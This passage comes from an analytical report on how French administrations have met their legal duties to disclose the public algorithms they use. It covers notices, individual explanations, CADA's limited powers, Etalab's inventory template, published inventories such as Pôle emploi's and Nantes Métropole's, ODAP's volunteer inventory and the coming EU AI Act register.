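- They could not tell which tools counted as algorithms. One official defined an algorithm as a "mill" for processing data.
- Legal, IT and operational departments all had a part in the work, often with nobody clearly in charge.
- They had no standard notice, and did not know how much detail an individual explanation required.

The students accepted some of this, but thought that the burden administrations expected was holding them back as much as the actual burden. Administrations that had organised themselves found the extra work modest compared with what the GDPR required. Administrations had also missed a chance to raise their difficulties by not contributing to the public online consultation on the 2016 bill. Etalab had only one lawyer on its staff, so it was poorly equipped to help.

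These reasons justify delays in explaining individual decisions better than delays in telling people that an algorithm was used. Reconstructing how an old, complicated system treated one person can take a lot of work, but adding a paragraph to a standard letter usually takes little, and by June 2020 Etalab was directing administrations to its model text. A tax or benefits agency also could not plausibly have doubted that its main calculation software was an algorithm.

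CNAF, the family-benefits agency, was nevertheless apparently still not using notices that winter. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question published on 22 December, the deputy Paula Forteza (2020) told the minister for solidarity and health that the family-benefit offices seemed to display none, in particular for claims to the *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people in work. She asked why such a technically minor measure was still missing after four years, and whether the decisions might be invalid, since they were obviously automated. The Assemblée's record shows no reply in the eighteen months before the question was withdrawn on 21 June 2022, when her mandate ended. The question does not prove that CNAF's decisions were void, but the government apparently did not confirm in that time that they were valid.

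By October 2024 the Defender of Rights was reporting much the same obstacles as the students had: unclear responsibilities, too little expertise, and uncertainty about what to put in notices and explanations. The Defender had received few complaints about algorithms. People tend to contest the outcome of a decision because they cannot see the process behind it. Those who ask for an explanation sometimes don't cite the relevant articles of the CRPA, and staff may then fail to recognise the request.

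The Defender recommended training for staff, template requests for the public, and a general right to explanation covering both fully and partly automated decisions. The Defender also called for more resources for Etalab or a dedicated body, and for examples of individual explanations in Etalab's guide. That last suggestion is good because the guide lists the four items without filling them in.

### Penalties and the limits of CADA

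The most common criticism of these duties is that agencies face no penalty for ignoring them. CADA's own general rapporteur, Caroline Gabez, made this criticism at a conference in Bordeaux in October 2022. In her contribution to the proceedings (Réveillère, 2023, *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique*), she wrote that the lack of sanctions in the CRPA provisions limits their effect, and that people very seldom bring such cases to CADA. In March 2026, Soizic Pénicaud of ODAP told deputies that there was still no sanction and suggested giving CADA more resources and powers, according to the Assemblée nationale record. There is no sign that the government has acted on this.

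CADA can only advise, so a person who is denied an explanation may still have to go to court, as the Etalab intern did to get the income-tax code. CADA's remit is also slightly unclear. Gabez considers that it can hear refusals under the algorithm provisions, while the Defender of Rights says that some of the CRPA's transparency rights fall outside its jurisdiction. They could both be right, because a refused explanation resembles the refused documents CADA usually reviews, but when a notice is missing there may be no refusal to examine.

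The critics are largely right about decision-support tools. For fully automated decisions, they overlook nullity, a penalty that the Defender recognises as an exception and that a court can impose without waiting for CADA. But nullity is hard to invoke because the person who could rely on it hasn't been told about the algorithm. Most taxpayers can guess that a computer worked out their bill, but someone whose benefit claim fails may have no idea that an algorithm was involved, and will need a lawyer or an association to spot the omission. It is unclear whether any court has yet annulled a decision on this ground, and the Defender's discussion of the penalty gives no example.

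In the same proceedings, edited by Réveillère, the law professor Noé Wagener argues that the transparency introduced in 2016 served as a major argument for allowing fully automated decisions in 2018. If so, an agency that automates its decisions and omits the notice is using that permission without providing the transparency that helped justify it.

One remedy would be to extend nullity to decisions that an algorithm only supports. A proposal made during the debates on the 2018 bill, set out in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), would have added this to the CRPA's article on notices, but the rule in force covers only fully automated decisions. The extension would give agencies a stronger reason to comply, but it could also put sound decisions at risk over a missing notice, including nursery places that a committee had properly awarded. A fine on the agency would avoid that problem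 and would not depend on the person concerned discovering the omission and going to court.

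## Inventories of public algorithms and how few were published

Only people who have received a decision get a notice or an individual explanation. The general information duty in article L.312-1-3 of the CRPA lets anyone, such as a journalist or a family thinking of applying for a nursery place, read the rules of an administration's main algorithms online without asking. It is also the easiest of the three duties for outsiders to check.

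### From published rules to an inventory

The duty to publish an inventory covers administrations with more than 50 full-time-equivalent staff and local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants, if their algorithms meet the four conditions for the transparency rules. Etalab's sheet on inventories joins the two thresholds with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a town of 3,000 people with 60 staff has to publish. Etalab also gives the wrong number for the article (L.312-1-2) but links to the right one.

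The article is about rules and does not mention an inventory, but Etalab presents it as requiring one. This is reasonable up to a point, because an administration can hardly identify its main algorithms without surveying them, though it could keep the survey internal. An agency could comply without an inventory by publishing the full rules of its only important algorithm. Listing thirty systems with a line on each would not be enough, because readers still wouldn't know the rules.

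Etalab's template covers much more than the law requires, but it is lax about the one thing the law does require. Etalab allows the relevant field, "operations performed by the algorithm", to be simple or complex depending on the type of algorithm, so an office could fill in every field and still not comply with the law.

Etalab interprets "main" to cover any algorithm that concerns many people, has important effects on a category of people, or both. An algorithm for school-canteen fees would qualify because of the number of families, and one for an allowance paid to a few hundred disabled residents would qualify because of its effect on them. Few algorithms fall outside this definition. It suits the purpose of the law, since a test based only on the number of people affected would excuse administrations from explaining some of their most serious decisions. A court could still read "main"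 more narrowly, as the one or two most important algorithms of each body.

### How Etalab made the template

Etalab developed the template with a working group that met from summer to December 2020. Soizic Pénicaud, who later co-founded ODAP, wrote Etalab's account of this work in the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* (2021). The members came from the education ministry, the customs department and the cities of Antibes and Lyon. All were volunteers who already believed in transparency, and some were close to having an inventory. Testing the template with them therefore revealed little about how a reluctant administration would cope with it.

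The group's most useful advice is to begin an inventory by asking each department what decisions it makes day to day, then work backwards to see whether any step is algorithmic, because people find it hard to say what an algorithm is. An early-childhood department that denies having any algorithms will readily say that it allocates nursery places. When asked how, it will describe the order in which the committee sees the files, and then the points grid.

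The group also learned that the officer in charge needs a mandate from someone senior, and that the staff who use a tool, not the IT department, hold most of the information about it. Because resources were scarce, the group recommended starting where transparency would be most useful. Lyon chose its social affairs departments because they make daily decisions about vulnerable people.

Etalab's sheet recommends having a single coordinator work with the people responsible for open data, operations, IT, data protection and legal affairs, along with senior managers and, in local government, elected officials. This is sensible for a ministry but might well discourage a small town.

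Etalab labelled the sheet a beta version and promised to add advice on where and in what form to publish an inventory. The March 2023 edition still includes that promise, but the advice has not been added. Etalab also meant to consult civil society and turn the list of fields into a data schema, a common format that would let anyone combine the inventories of different administrations. It is unclear whether Etalab did either.

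### What an entry contains

The template has four groups of fields:

| Group | What the administration fills in |
|---|---|
| The administration | Name, department in charge, contact, date of last update |
| The decision and the algorithm's part in it | Name of the algorithm, context, purpose, point at which it intervenes, level of automation, legal basis |
| The impact of the decision | Number of decisions a year, whether they concern the public or internal matters, who is affected and whether the effects are important |
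| The algorithm's internal workings | Data, their sources and how they were collected; whether people wrote the rules or the system uses machine learning; operations performed |

Etalab also suggests linking to related material, such as the source code or a flowchart. The group wanted a compromise between full transparency and what agencies could manage. It also intended the entries to help staff answer individual requests. The fields on data and operations overlap with what an individual explanation must contain, so an office that has completed them has already done part of that work.

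The template has no field for the supplier, the cost, or the results of any test for errors or bias. A reader could learn how a scoring tool works, but not how well it works or whether a private company built it.

### A published entry: registering as a jobseeker

The public employment agency began publishing before the template existed. Pôle emploi's *Notification d'inscription* (2019) describes how it handles an application to register as a jobseeker. The data include the applicant's name, date and place of birth, sex and nationality, the social security number if there is one and, for those who need a residence permit, its number and expiry date. They come from the applicant, the national pension fund (CNAV) and the interior ministry. The program then makes five checks:

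1. **Identity.** It matches French and other EU nationals against CNAV's records, and everyone else against the interior ministry's.
2. **Access to the labour market.** The applicant must be at least 16, unless an exemption applies, and foreign nationals who need a permit must have one that allows registration.
3. **Address.** The applicant must declare a home in France, with some exceptions and special arrangements for people such as those without a fixed address.
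4. **Job search.** The applicant must declare that they are looking for work and available for it.
5. **Sanctions.** Someone whom the agency has struck off cannot apply again until the day after the sanction ends.

If any of the first four checks fails, the automated process stops and an adviser takes over. The program can register someone on its own, but it cannot refuse them on those grounds without a human. An applicant would be unlikely to guess this significant safeguard from the decision alone. Pôle emploi does not explain what happens when the fifth check fails.

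The entry lacks the number of decisions made each year, the date of the last update and a link to the code, all of which the later template includes. It probably still satisfies the statute, because a reader can follow the main rules from start to finish.

Pôle emploi's entry on ending a registration, *Décision de cessation d'inscription* (2019), is less satisfactory, although the decision is more serious for the jobseeker. It gives grounds such as failing to renew the registration each month or being away from home for more than 35 days in a calendar year, but the list begins with "notably", so there may be others. The agency decides automatically unless the situation "requires particular examination", but does not explain which situations do.

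### The published lists and their upkeep

Etalab's sheet cites three French lists, from Antibes, Nantes Métropole and Pôle emploi, and foreign examples from Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York. Antibes was the first to use the template, to list seven algorithms.

Nantes Métropole committed to more transparency in a data charter in 2019. Its list covers tools that calculate aid, set fees or produce invoices, according to Adams's *Consultation on the public algorithms of Nantes Metropole (France)* (2022). One of them determines who gets a free or reduced-fare travel pass. IRCAI's *Solidarity-based transport pricing at Nantes Métropole*, an entry in a catalogue of AI uses, reports that town hall staff enter the household's income and composition into software that Nantes developed itself, which gives an immediate answer. The code is public. Another tool works out who is eligible for help with water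 bills. Publishing these tools is useful, but they are fairly simple calculations that a city can disclose without much risk of embarrassment.

There is little evidence that anyone keeps the lists up to date. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Inventaire des algorithmes utilisés par la Ville d'Antibes*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the Antibes inventory as active. That suggests the inventory is still online, but not that the city has revised it. The two Pôle emploi documents on France Travail's website still use the agency's old name, and their file names date them to June 2019. France Travail may have published newer ones elsewhere on the site. It is unclear when Nantes last revised its list.

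No one seems to have counted all the inventories in France. For a rough sense of scale, public bodies had 1,943 officers responsible for document requests in 2023, according to the Independent Reporting Mechanism's *Results Report* on the French open-government plan for 2021-2023. These bodies are not exactly the ones that the general information duty covers, but a handful of inventories is clearly very few by comparison.

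### Instructions to the ministries

None of the three lists came from a ministry. On 27 April 2021 the Prime Minister sent ministers a circular on data, algorithms and source code, asking them to get personally involved and to open up public algorithms further. DINUM's director followed up on 23 September with a note to the ministries' data administrators, *Cadre interministériel d'administration de la donnée* (2021). In it, he told administrations to inventory the algorithms that make individual decisions, unless a protected secret applies, and referred them to Etalab's guide.

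The note's instruction was clear but weak. It set no deadline for the inventory and did not explicitly require administrations to publish it, although it did require them to identify and publish a list of their source codes. DINUM also promised to update a public table every quarter showing which datasets, programming interfaces and source codes ministries had announced and which they had actually opened. The table did not track algorithms, so it would not show whether a ministry was late in following the instruction.

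In December 2021 the inventory became commitment 44 of DINUM's *Plan d'action pour un Gouvernement Ouvert* (2021). DINUM undertook to help ministries and central administrations compile their inventories, with Etalab running another working group. DINUM argued that neither administrations nor users had a complete view of the systems in use, and that the first volunteers had begun to question their own procedures simply by making a list. The two milestones were to start the inventories between September 2021 and March 2022 and to carry out an interim evaluation by the end of 2022. Neither specified how many ministries should take part or what they should have published by then.

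The Independent Reporting Mechanism, which assesses national plans for the Open Government Partnership, rated completion of this commitment as "limited" and found no notable results. Ministries had published roadmaps, but the government reported that the milestones were delayed, and the reviewers received no evidence of an evaluation. By contrast, 48 of the plan's 59 commitments were complete or substantially complete.

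The reviewers rated the commitment's potential "unclear" and decided that it lacked an "open government lens", their test of whether a commitment serves openness. The project was meant to show citizens which algorithms the state uses, but its two milestones covered only work inside government, so DINUM could have met both without showing the public anything new. It is unclear whether the 2023-2025 plan still covered the subject.

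### ODAP's inventory and the Dutch register

Because the state had published so little, volunteers began their own inventory. Pénicaud founded ODAP in November 2024 with the sociologist Camille Girard-Chanudet and the designer Estelle Hary. The association has no funding, and 70 volunteers contributed to its 2025 edition. In March 2026 Pénicaud told deputies that the inventory contained 120 systems, according to the Assemblée nationale record. ODAP had found budget information for about 14 of them, mostly in reports by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, or in applications to a government fund for public-service reform. The inventory also records which information ODAP could not find.

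ODAP's count of 120 systems does not measure compliance with the 2016 law. The inventory probably omits many systems that the law covers, because ODAP considers publication the administration's job and does not aim to be exhaustive. It also includes systems that the law does not cover, such as software that removes names from court judgments or transcribes archive recordings for the national audiovisual institute.

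Pénicaud contrasted this with the Dutch register, which contained 1,384 systems, more than eleven times as many for a much smaller country. The comparison is not quite fair to France, because the Dutch register is official and unpaid volunteers compiled the French list, but France's lack of an official list is more telling. A register makes it easier to ask questions about a harmful system, but people still have to ask them, and Pénicaud added that the Dutch register had not prevented a recent new scandal over a predictive system.

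### A map of AI projects

The state has begun to list its AI projects, though for a different reason. In April 2026, three government inspectorates published *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). It reports that DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products in central government, without claiming to be exhaustive. The number of projects per ministry ranged from 0 to 74.

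The second proposal is for every administration to map its AI projects, keep the map up to date and make it available. Ministries' general secretariats, national social security funds and associations of elected officials could each take charge of a map. The stated aim is to show which services already exist and avoid duplication.

This would be a good way to save money, but it would not fulfil the general information duty. The map would include a ministry's drafting assistant, which makes no decisions about people, and leave out a points grid or an ordinary benefit calculator because neither is AI. An official looking for a tool to reuse also has little need to know the rules it applies to a particular household. It would make sense to add the legally required information to the same map, since the same staff would have to supply much of it, but the proposal does not mention this.

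### Why so few administrations published

In 2021, Pénicaud partly blamed a lack of guidance, saying that agencies did not know how to inventory algorithms or what to include. This excuse was fair before February 2021 but much weaker afterwards, when any office could download the template. Doubts about what counts as an algorithm, which had also delayed the notices, did not justify leaving out a ministry's best-known systems.

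A shortage of staff is a better explanation, but it explains why inventories were incomplete more than why they were missing. Antibes produced seven entries with far fewer people than a ministry has, and a ministry could have started with one or two algorithms, as the working group's advice on priorities implied.

A weak mandate probably matters more. The law had no penalties, and the written instruction that ministries had from September 2021 came with no deadline or public tracking. DINUM's count of AI products suggests that administrations can report what they use when asked. Pénicaud has also seen real growth in the inventories that administrations keep for internal use. If both are right, much of the difficulty is in publishing inventories rather than compiling them.

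Pénicaud attributes the reluctance to share information to administrative culture, and told deputies that many algorithms could be made public without major problems. As a former DINUM employee, Pénicaud knows the problem from the inside, but also has a cause to promote. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since an office that fears criticism and one that has other priorities both publish nothing. It does fit Pénicaud's observation that the most critical systems are often the least public, a pattern that staff shortages alone would not produce.

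If the mandate is the main problem, a deadline and a public table showing which ministries had published their inventories would be an easy remedy. DINUM already had such a table for source code. Reluctant ministries might publish entries with very little detail, but outsiders could still use them to work out what to ask about.

### What the EU register would add

Article 49 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will create another kind of inventory, a largely public EU database where public authorities must register their use of most of the AI systems that the Act lists as "high-risk". The Act's list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, decide on admission to education or sort emergency calls. Authorities must also provide summaries of their assessments of each system's impact on fundamental rights and, where relevant, on data protection, whereas Etalab's template includes neither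 summary.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU database will also omit much of what French law covers. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote, which excludes most tax and benefit calculations. Whether CNAF's logistic regression counts as AI is debatable. Entries on policing, migration and border control will be in a non-public section. Pénicaud suggested to deputies that the Act's documentation requirements could be adapted for systems outside its scope. Unless France does something similar, the nursery grid, the Nantes travel pass and the five checks on a new jobseeker will probably appear only in the inventories that French administrations choose to publish.
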